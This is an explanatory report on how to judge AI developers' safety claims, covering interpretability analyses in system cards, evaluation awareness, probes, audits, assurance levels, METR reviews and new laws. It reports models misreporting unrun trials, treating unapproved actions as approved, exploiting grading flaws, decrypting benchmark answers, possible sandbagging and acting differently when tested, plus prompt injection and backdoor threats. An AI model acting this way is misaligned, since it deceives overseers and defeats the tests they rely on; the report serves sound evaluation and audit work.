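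The test conditions also put the SAE at a disadvantage. It came from another company, Goodfire, and may have lacked features for the behaviours that the researchers added. The tool read activations from 50 generic prompts, which might never trigger a behaviour confined to special contexts. The benchmark is therefore good evidence against assuming that an SAE will reveal a hidden problem, but weaker evidence about the limits of what a well-chosen SAE could do.

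None of the 14 behaviours is a weakness to jailbreaks or injected instructions. The secret loyalties are the most closely related to a class of attack, since they resemble what a data poisoner might plant. A developer that cites success in games like these as evidence about prompt injection would be assuming, without testing, that the result applies to a different problem.

### White-box sections of system cards

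Anthropic includes white-box analyses in its cards partly because it cannot rely on what its models write. According to the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

The methods have changed within a year. For Mythos Preview, an automated pipeline sampled transcripts during training and looked for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features linked to reward hacking (gaming the grader), deception, awareness of being evaluated, and distress, according to *Section 4b* of the summary that lists the features. The analyses of Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 instead used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which writes a plain-English explanation of the activation at one token. These explanations are easier to read than an SAE's fixed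 list of features, which must be interpreted, but they can be fluent and wrong, and the September card gives no error rate for them.

A Claude-based investigator read transcripts from Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, and looked for places where the NLA's explanations diverged from the transcripts. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

In one simulated conversation lasting many months, a user became heavily dependent on the model. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting that the user turn to friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the NLA described parts of it as a graded exercise. In another case, the model could not run code but reported that its new game strategy "wins decisively" in its own trials. According to the NLA's explanation at that point, the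 model had never run them.

Anthropic also found cases where the readouts indicated that the model had chosen a harmful action before it began to reason about whether to take it, or that it was treating something as approved when the user had not approved it. Anthropic concluded that these patterns matched those in earlier models and that none indicated significant misalignment.

Behavioural monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts as concerning, so they cannot show how common the patterns are in ordinary use. The sample would also miss problems that left no trace in behaviour, which are the ones interpretability is most needed to find. All the activations came from an early snapshot, and later training may have changed the model.

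No part of the analysis measures resistance to an attacker. The card's jailbreak and injection results are in its cybersecurity and agentic safety chapters and are based only on the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz's outline of the Fable 5.2 card also places the white-box section in the alignment chapter, well apart from prompt injection.

One of the September patterns is relevant to jailbreak testing. In some transcripts, the readouts indicated that the model represented the situation as a staged test of whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. If this is common in red-team exercises, a real attacker may not be able to reproduce some of the recorded failures. Anthropic does not report how many transcripts showed this pattern, so readers cannot adjust published attack success rates for it.

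The card's check for sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests relied on transcripts, not the model's internals. A grader read 500 transcripts from biology and chemistry tests and 300 from cyber tests, and scored none above 1 out of 10 for signs of deliberate underperformance. The transcripts could look the same if the model were sandbagging skilfully.

### Models that recognise tests

More testing cannot remove the limit that test recognition places on behavioural evidence. Suppose an unsafe model has a 90% chance of recognising a test at the outset and then behaving well throughout. It will pass at least 90% of the time, whether the test has 500 prompts or 500,000, so a clean result can never cut the odds that a model is unsafe by more than a tenth. Kaur uses a theorem from information theory to show this more generally. If everything the testers see passes through one decision by the model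 about how to behave under test, they cannot learn more by combining many sources of evidence than they would from knowing that decision. Activations are useful here because they may contain information that the decision keeps out of the model's answers.

It is easy to document that a model has recognized a test when it acts on that knowledge. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while searching the web for hard-to-find facts, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Recognition is harder to find when the model doesn't reveal it. Anthropic wrote in June that Fable 5 showed significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always put it into words.

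For the card for Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the awareness's effect on behaviour.

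That objection is strong. Some of the other 57% of transcripts also show recognition, because scores from 2 to 5 include cases where the awareness is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A judge that connects a readout to a choice is also interpreting a transcript, not intervening in the model. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to suppress the representation and see what the model did differently. The white-box section of the Mythos Preview card describes inhibiting such representations, so Anthropic has the means to do this.

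A model that thinks it is being evaluated may behave better or worse, and nobody can safely guess which. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation firm Apollo Research found that a model's reasoning about being evaluated reduced its covert misbehaviour. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised an artificial scenario. Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge.

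A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can also change quickly between versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

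This work took a few days and covered a single task, chosen because an earlier experiment had suggested it would be revealing, and the author calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 also still exploited a grading flaw in a different task that was not designed as a trap. Between the two versions, the internal measure in Anthropic's figures rose from 35% to 43%, while the effect of that one line in this experiment grew from 4 percentage points to 27. The tasks differ, so the numbers don't have to move together, but no one would have expected the change in behaviour from the internal measure alone.

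All of this evidence concerns a model's own conduct. In attack tests, a model's awareness that it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. The published success rate would be too low if the model becomes more careful when it notices an automated jailbreak, or too high if it treats the exercise as a hacking puzzle. A developer could check for this bias by repeating its jailbreak and injection tests with that awareness suppressed, and publish both rates.

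An outside evaluator would need more access than usual to check such a claim. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, examined Mythos 5.2 before release using the developer interface and some information from Anthropic. That was enough for METR's purpose, which was to judge the model's ability to do AI research, but an ordinary interface does not return the activations needed to reproduce the 43% figure.

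### Detectors as safeguards and as evidence

Developers can use the same linear probe as a safeguard or as evidence. The safeguard runs while customers use the model and triggers a block, a warning or a switch to another model. To gather evidence, researchers run the probe on a chosen set of transcripts and use its readings to support a conclusion about what the model represents or intends.

A safeguard can work without being right about what the model "thinks". A probe that has learned some accidental feature of attacks, such as odd formatting, may still block most of them for a while. Customers need to know how many attacks get past the whole system and how many harmless requests it stops. Anthropic's coding tests of Fable 5.1 with and without the injection probes are evidence about how many attacks get through, and they would be equally convincing if the probes worked by some other means.

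Because real attacks are rare, even a safeguard that seldom flags harmless messages can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a probe catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a million messages will produce 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. That might be tolerable if a flag only triggers a second check that uses more compute, but not if it ends the conversation.

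A probe is not reliable evidence if it responds to features that merely happen to correlate with what it is meant to detect. A probe for "intends to deceive" that actually responds to long or formal answers would support a false conclusion, however accurate it was on the researchers' own examples. Its accuracy also isn't evidence of robustness to jailbreaks unless the researchers tested it on jailbreaks. An internal detector can also be attacked, whatever it is used for, because someone may find inputs that cause harm while keeping its readings low.

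A developer that says it "uses probes to detect misuse" is describing a safeguard, and the right response is to ask for the results of attacks on the protected system. If the developer says that "probes found no sign of deception", it is reporting a clean result. As with any clean result, this needs a positive control, meaning a test that shows the probes can detect deception when it is present.

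### What an unpublished SAE analysis can support

Suppose a launch post states that the developer used sparse autoencoders to examine how its new model responds to jailbreaks and found that the model "recognises harmful intent". If the developer publishes nothing more, an outsider can conclude that someone looked and found at least one feature that seemed to fit that description. The outsider can reasonably credit the developer with taking the question seriously, but has almost no reason to revise an estimate of how often jailbreaks succeed.

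Part of the difficulty is that an SAE has so many features that some can appear to detect harmful prompts by chance. If each of 100,000 features were active at random on half of all prompts, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being active on all five harmful prompts in a test and none of the five harmless ones, so about 98 features would do so by luck. Real features are active much less often, which lowers that number, but analysts also accept imperfect matches, which raises it. A reader who sees only the selected feature cannot tell whether it was tested fairly.

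The developer could make the analysis checkable by releasing:

- the exact model version and layer, with the SAE's encoder and decoder weights;
- the activations for a published set of prompts, or an interface that computes them, because the SAE's weights are useless without something to feed in;
- the attack success rate when the model runs on the SAE's reconstructions, next to the normal rate;
- a sample of texts across the feature's whole range, including weak activations, so that others can judge the name;
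- how many features the team searched, and whether it fixed the feature and threshold before seeing the test attacks;
- results on attack families that the team had held out, compared with a linear probe and with a filter that reads only the text;
- the effect of steering on both harmful and harmless requests, with random directions as a control.

AuditBench comes close to this standard, though it addresses a different question. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and investigator, so anyone who thinks a better SAE would have outperformed the other tools can test one. Developers of commercial models will rarely release this much, because activations and SAE weights may reveal trade secrets or help an attacker.

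The developer could still take a blind prediction test, which reveals neither. An outsider writes 40 new attacks, and the developer uses its feature to pick the ten most likely to succeed before anyone scores the model's responses. If ten of the 40 succeed, random guessing would identify 2.5 of them on average. If the feature identified eight, and a filter reading the same 40 texts did clearly worse, the result would show that the feature helps predict the success of attacks the developer had never seen.

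## What an independent audit can confirm

An auditor's job is to check a company's claims without relying on the company's word. An outsider who gives a developer a blind prediction test is already doing part of that job. Accountants have long audited financial statements this way, and most proposals for auditing AI developers use their terms.

### Assurance in accounting

An audit starts from an assertion by the company, such as that its stock is worth £10 million. The auditor compares the assertion with criteria, in this case the accounting rules for valuing stock, and gathers evidence by counting goods and reading invoices. The auditor reports a conclusion to people who could not check for themselves, such as investors.

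An auditor could neither confirm nor refute the claim "Our email assistant resists prompt injection" because it includes no criterion for resistance. The insurer could supply one, for example, that planted emails succeed in no more than 5% of mailbox scenarios when the attacker has 200 attempts at each scenario and can revise the emails between attempts.

Accountants offer different levels of confidence depending on how much work they do. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, and gives an opinion that the assertion is fair. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, mostly asking questions and looking for figures that don't fit, and concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the assertion is wrong. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out steps the client specified and reports the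 results without drawing a conclusion.

A developer's statement that testers found no universal jailbreak resembles limited assurance, in which an accountant reports finding no sign of a material problem. But professional standards govern the accountant's work, and red teaming has no comparable rules. The outside results in system cards are closer to agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant reports findings without drawing a conclusion. For example, the Fable 5.1 card gives Trajectory Labs' hours, requests and candidate breaks, and readers must judge what these figures imply. This kind of engagement could still suit the insurer well, because the insurer could specify the attack it fears and get the counts for that attack.

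Brundage and colleagues warn of an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise less. A similar gap could easily arise in AI if buyers take "independently audited" to mean "secure".

### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, which uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accountant examines the supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier wishes, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

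In a typical SOC 2 test, the accountant picks a sample of former employees and checks that the company closed their accounts on time. This provides useful evidence about theft of weights and tampering with training data, because both can depend on who can access the files. It provides hardly any evidence about jailbreaks or prompt injection. If one of the controls is "we red-team every model before release", the accountant looks for records that the red teaming took place, so the company could pass even if the red team defeated the model's safeguards every time.

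ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how organisations manage AI. Before certifying an organisation, a certification body checks that it has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems, reviews its own work and corrects problems. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate, so a developer whose coding agent failed most attack tests could still be certified if it had assessed the risk and followed its own procedures.

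Some newer schemes add technical tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, a company that writes standards for insuring AI. The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification that includes testing AI agents and retesting them every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, so she has an interest in their success. The combination comes closer to what the insurer needs, but the certificate would still have to be accompanied by details of the attacks tested, the number of attempts and the results. Quarterly retesting is also infrequent for a product whose safeguards may change within weeks.

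### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues adapt these ideas to AI developers with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The auditor takes much of what the company says on trust at AAL-1 and verifies more of it directly at each higher level.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, with classifiers on or off; some internal information | Private test sets, limited red teaming, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic safeguard failures; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to elicit; practice that departs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
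| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; sample logs; internal safety arguments; part of the training data; staff in several departments | Rerunning a sample of internal tests; extensive red teaming; comparing tested and deployed models | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
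| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any process | Continuous monitoring; interpretability research; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware supplies |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; physical sites; full access for several audit teams | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

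Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. They want every frontier developer to have at least an AAL-1 audit and the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon. They concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

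Assurance levels mainly grade how far an auditor depends on the company's honesty, and are a poorer guide to how hard the auditor attacked the model. A skilled red team with three weeks of ordinary access might learn more about prompt injection than auditors on a multiyear engagement who used a weak automated attacker. An audit report on attack resistance should therefore give the assurance level and the strength of the attack, and ideally the same attack's success rate on a system known to be vulnerable.

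The level a buyer needs also depends on the type of attack. An AAL-1 audit can produce good evidence about jailbreaks, because the auditor queries the model as attackers do. It provides almost no evidence about data poisoning beyond the company's own statements about training. The auditor sees part of the training data at AAL-2 and all of it only at AAL-3.

An accurate finding about one component can also mislead readers about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor may examine the flagship product and miss a riskier variant made for a single customer. Settings may change after the audit. Components that are each safe may form an unsafe system when an agent links them. A company may defend its public interface well but store its model weights carelessly.

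### One claim about prompt injection at three levels

Suppose the developer of the insurer's email assistant claims that it resists planted instructions. The table gives invented statements that an auditor could sign at each of the first three levels.

| Level | Possible wording | What the insurer must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | "In three weeks, an attacker that could revise its emails made 200 attempts in each of 40 mailbox scenarios. None succeeded. The developer told us that customers receive the same safeguards." | That the developer's statement is true, and that the attacker was any good |
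| AAL-2 | "Over four months, we reproduced the developer's tests and ran our own with the injection probes off and on. The attacker breached 18 of 40 scenarios without the probes and one with them. Answers from customer accounts matched the tested system's." | That areas we did not sample resemble those we did, and that nothing has changed since |
| AAL-3 | "Since January, we have monitored every change to the model, its safeguards and its permissions, and repeated our attack after each. The attacker never breached more than two of 40 scenarios. This conclusion lapses if a change goes live before we retest." | That the monitoring works, and that real attackers are no better than ours |

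The AAL-2 result is stronger evidence than the AAL-1 result, even though AAL-1 had fewer breaches. Zero breaches in 40 scenarios gives a 95% upper bound of about 7% on the share of similar scenarios that the attacker could breach, and one breach gives about 11%. But the 18 AAL-2 breaches without probes prove that the attack works, so the single breach with probes is good evidence that the probes stop it. The absence of breaches at AAL-1 could mean either that the assistant is robust or that the attacker is weak.

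Even the AAL-3 wording covers only the attacker that the auditor used. In Google DeepMind's experiments, a newer attacking model succeeded in scenarios where older models had failed. To notice that kind of change, an auditor would have to update the attacker as well as monitor the product.

The AAL-3 wording includes an expiry condition, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for every certification. The auditor lists the model version, safeguards and deployment route that the conclusion depends on, and downgrades the conclusion if any of them changes materially. There is no agreed definition yet of a material change to an AI system. Giving the insurer's assistant permission to send money would surely count, but changing its greeting probably would not.

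### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

An auditor's results apply to customers only if customers use the system the auditor attacked. The easiest check is to send the same prompts many times to the audited system and the one customers use, then compare the answers statistically. Brundage and colleagues include this at AAL-2, where auditors develop "statistical model signatures", patterns of output that identify a model.

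Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to a certain question with probability *p*₁ and the deployed one with probability *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

answers from each system. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, about 95 answers from each are enough. If they are 60% and 55%, the auditor needs about 1,500. Using many different prompts helps, because two models that agree on one question may differ clearly on another.

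A statistical difference could come from a changed system prompt or a different randomness setting, so it does not prove that the weights differ. If the auditor finds no difference, the two systems behave alike on those prompts, to within the precision of the sample, but they may still differ in rare behaviour. No such comparison would detect the signature-based backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

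The auditor also has to collect the deployed system's answers through ordinary customer accounts, because a company could send requests from a known auditor to a better-protected model. Even if the company is honest and the weights match exactly, the model may answer auditors differently. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports an experiment by the nonprofit lab Transluce that kept the tasks the same and varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer apparent AI lab employees more cautiously.

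Cryptographic signatures differ from statistical ones. A program computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the weights file, and the developer signs it with a secret key. An auditor who later gets the same hash from a file knows it is the one the developer signed. The auditor cannot tell from the hash whether the company's servers are using that file to answer customers.

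Hardware attestation addresses that gap. A chip with a built-in key measures the software a machine has loaded and signs the measurement so that someone elsewhere can check it. The measurement can include the hash of the weights. Brundage and colleagues reserve this for AAL-4, along with taking some chips apart to look for tampering. In early trials, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip meant to keep their contents from the machine's operator. By January 2026, the trials had covered only small systems not in commercial use.

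| Check | What a match proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | Any difference on the tested prompts is probably small | Rare behaviour, secret triggers and later changes |
| Signed hash of the weights | The file has not changed since the developer signed it | Whether customers' requests reach that file |
| Hardware attestation | A particular machine loaded particular software and weights | Other machines, tampered chips, and services outside the measured software |

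None of these checks measures resistance to attack. A model that follows every planted instruction can still have a valid signature and run on attested hardware. Identity checks help a buyer judge resistance only if the model has already been tested against attacks, because they let the buyer apply those results to the deployed product.

Audits also have to cover everything that can affect an answer. An auditor who verified only Fable 5.1's weights would have missed Claude Opus 4.8, the substitute model through which the coding attacks succeeded.

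### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, and its October 2026 review shows what an outside assessor can do with limited access. The review concerns misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, so it is not evidence about resistance to jailbreaks or prompt injection.

Anthropic argued in its August report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It supported this with eight main claims, including that unknown severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely and that its own safeguards would probably limit the damage from some kinds of misalignment. Another claim, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, comes closest to covering a class of attack because it overlaps with backdoors. None of the claims is about how often attackers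 succeed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed whether the evidence Anthropic had assembled justified its conclusion. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". They did not have the access to staff and records that Anthropic announced for METR that month.

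The auditors' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

METR's reason for agreeing that the risk was low matters as much as the agreement, and quoting only the agreement leaves it out. If the models were safe in July because they could not do enough harm, the conclusion weakens with every more capable release. A conclusion based on safeguards might have carried over to later models that kept them.

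The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public documents could not have corrected for the missing examples. The reviewers ran no tests of their own, but access to one confidential document was enough to change their assessment of the monitoring.

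Brundage and colleagues count METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for that review. The October 2026 review arguably falls short of AAL-1, which normally includes testing the model.

Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) set out a more detailed disagreement, based on deeper access. The reviewers used a private version of the same August report and extensive internal data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and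 a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. The duration, interviews and internal records resemble AAL-2, but METR examined the pace of research and did not test the models' defences.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

Accounting scandals such as Enron and Wirecard show what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor specializing in frontier AI would struggle to stay below that, since six clients of equal size would each supply about 17%. Brundage and colleagues recommend urgent work on ways to pay auditors without direct payments from the companies they audit.

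Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. But an auditor can be dependent in other ways. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Accountants with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

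METR's record partly rebuts the charge. Its reviewers have repeatedly and publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of a section in Anthropic's February report, after finding that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. But in all these reviews, the reviewers agreed, or left room to agree, that current risk was low. The reviews therefore do not show what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model. Gyges's point about revocable access is harder to answer, because an evaluator's personal integrity does not give them a right to continued access.

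Anthropic's new arrangement with outside evaluators increases both their access and the risk that they will lose their independence. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's, and wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that embedding auditors with staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, shares that worry but also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and public disclosure of financial ties. These measures would reduce the conflict of interest while still allowing auditors to work on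 site.

The company can also influence a result by choosing what the auditor examines. Desai points out that customers may take a favourable report with a narrow scope as a general endorsement. An auditor that tests only coding agents could truthfully give a developer a clean report while the developer's email agent leaks records. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. If a company refuses access without good reason, they think auditors should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can.

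Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the October review or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor edits in response to its comments but did not change their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto generally makes favourable reviews weaker evidence, because readers never learn how many unfavourable ones a company has blocked.

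The November terms were better in one respect. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on what was missing. Readers know that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research, but they still can't check the reasoning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised not to redact findings merely because they are unfavourable, but Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question". Neither Anthropic nor METR is neutral, but a neutral person with access to the full text could settle such disputes.

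### Developers' concerns about secrecy and cost

Anthropic withholds some information from the public because it could aid misuse or is commercially sensitive. Sharing it even with evaluators carries a risk, because attackers can target them too. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models. In May they had probed its systems and tried, but failed, to obtain internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they accessed nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

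Those incidents strengthen the argument for having auditors work inside secure environments, but they do not justify refusing access. Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors, penetration testers and possible buyers. In mergers, "clean teams" see the most sensitive material and take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Auditors also need to keep their tests confidential. A developer that can record the attacks in a private test can train its next model on them, and the test will then overstate that model's resistance to new attacks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent.

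The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes its members' approach in Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It lists three purposes for outside assessment, which would apply to prompt injection as follows:

- To confirm a developer's result, an assessor might rerun its injection test, check whether the test measures what matters, or review the reasoning from the results to the safety claim.
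- To test robustness, an assessor would attack the same product with methods of its own choosing.
- To supplement the developer's staff, an outside specialist might build test scenarios that the developer lacks the expertise or time to create.

Only the first two check a developer's claim. When a system card mentions an outside firm, readers should find out whether the firm chose its attacks and judged the results or supplied a service under the developer's direction. METR's October review fits the Forum's description of a holistic review, in which assessors examine how the developer argues from its evidence to its conclusion. Assessors who only read the argument can find weak inferences in it but may miss a flaw in the tests that produced the evidence.

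The Frontier Model Forum also cautions that full replication takes a lot of time and computing, and that exact replication may be impossible if it would reveal proprietary methods. Models give varying answers to the same prompt. These limits apply more to repeating an entire test suite than to checking one important result. An auditor could rerun a random sample of injection scenarios with modest time and computing, and take more samples to account for the variation between answers. The Forum recommends concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

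Cost matters most for smaller developers, and Desai fears it could keep them from taking part. Anthropic can easily afford $300,000 for an AAL-1 audit, but that price could be prohibitive for a company that adapts an open-weight model for insurers. Such a company might do better to commission agreed-upon procedures for the one or two attacks its customers care about.

### Auditor standards and accreditation

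In September 2026, Krywko reported that no standard existed for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Desai found that the White House accord signed that month calls for outside auditors or evaluators but does not define who qualifies or what independence requires.

AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent audits of AI developers, helped develop the assurance levels, and the lead author, Miles Brundage, works there. The AI Evaluator Forum has produced AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. Under AEF-1, payment must not depend on the result, and evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest and be free to choose their methods. These rules are meant to make evaluations fair, but they do not set how many attempts an attacker should have or what success rate is acceptable, so two evaluators could both follow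 them and reach very different conclusions about the same email assistant.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities, so that an auditor might qualify in information security but not in biology. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. It would inspect auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation, but like the accreditation programme, it remains a proposal.

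In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that auditing is the right place to start. She argues that companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A certificate issued now could make an unsettled judgement look like a verified fact.

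That objection is serious for audits of misalignment, where METR's reviewers doubted the methods. It is weaker for prompt injection, because a developer can state the scenarios, the permissions and the number of attempts, and an outsider can count the successes. Data poisoning is more like Cotra's problem, because nobody can reliably confirm that a large model has no backdoor.

Accreditation for attack testing could include a practical exam. An oversight body could give candidate auditors several AI agents, some with known weaknesses to planted instructions, and record how many weaknesses each auditor found and how many false alarms it raised. If an auditor later reported finding no weaknesses in a product, buyers could consider that report alongside the auditor's measured detection rate.

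## What laws and voluntary agreements require

Until recently, developers decided for themselves whether to commission an audit and what to publish about attacks. Several governments have begun to limit that choice. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in Europe, and the White House has obtained voluntary promises from six companies. Many of these rules are new or have not yet taken effect.

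| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, not yet in force | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, not yet in force | 1 January 2027; risk frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted in 2026 | Auditing standards and a registry of auditors to follow |
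| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 | Study under way; licensing bill possible in early 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| US access before release | Voluntary, text unpublished | Order signed 2 June 2026 |

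The next table compares what the instruments require of developers. It leaves out SB 813, AB 1405 and HB 797, which concern auditors.

| Instrument | Developer must disclose | Attacks named | Who checks, with what access | What the public sees | Penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Risk framework; report on each new model | Theft of or tampering with unreleased weights | No outside audit | Both documents, with redactions | Up to $1 million |
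| New York RAISE Act | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same | No outside audit | The same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California | The same | Yearly independent auditor, with all "reasonably necessary" materials | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Test results and methods, to the regulator | Adversarial testing; the Code mentions jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks | The Commission, with access up to source code; outside evaluators under the Code | Some summaries | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, for misleading the Commission |
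| White House accord | Nothing to the public | None | An auditor the company hires, with unspecified access | No audit report required | None |
| US access before release | The model itself, to the government | Unknown | Federal agencies, up to 30 days early | Nothing | Unknown |

### State laws written for catastrophes

The three state laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a core regulatory template. The first, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), places its main duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. For each new or substantially modified model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can do this in a system card.

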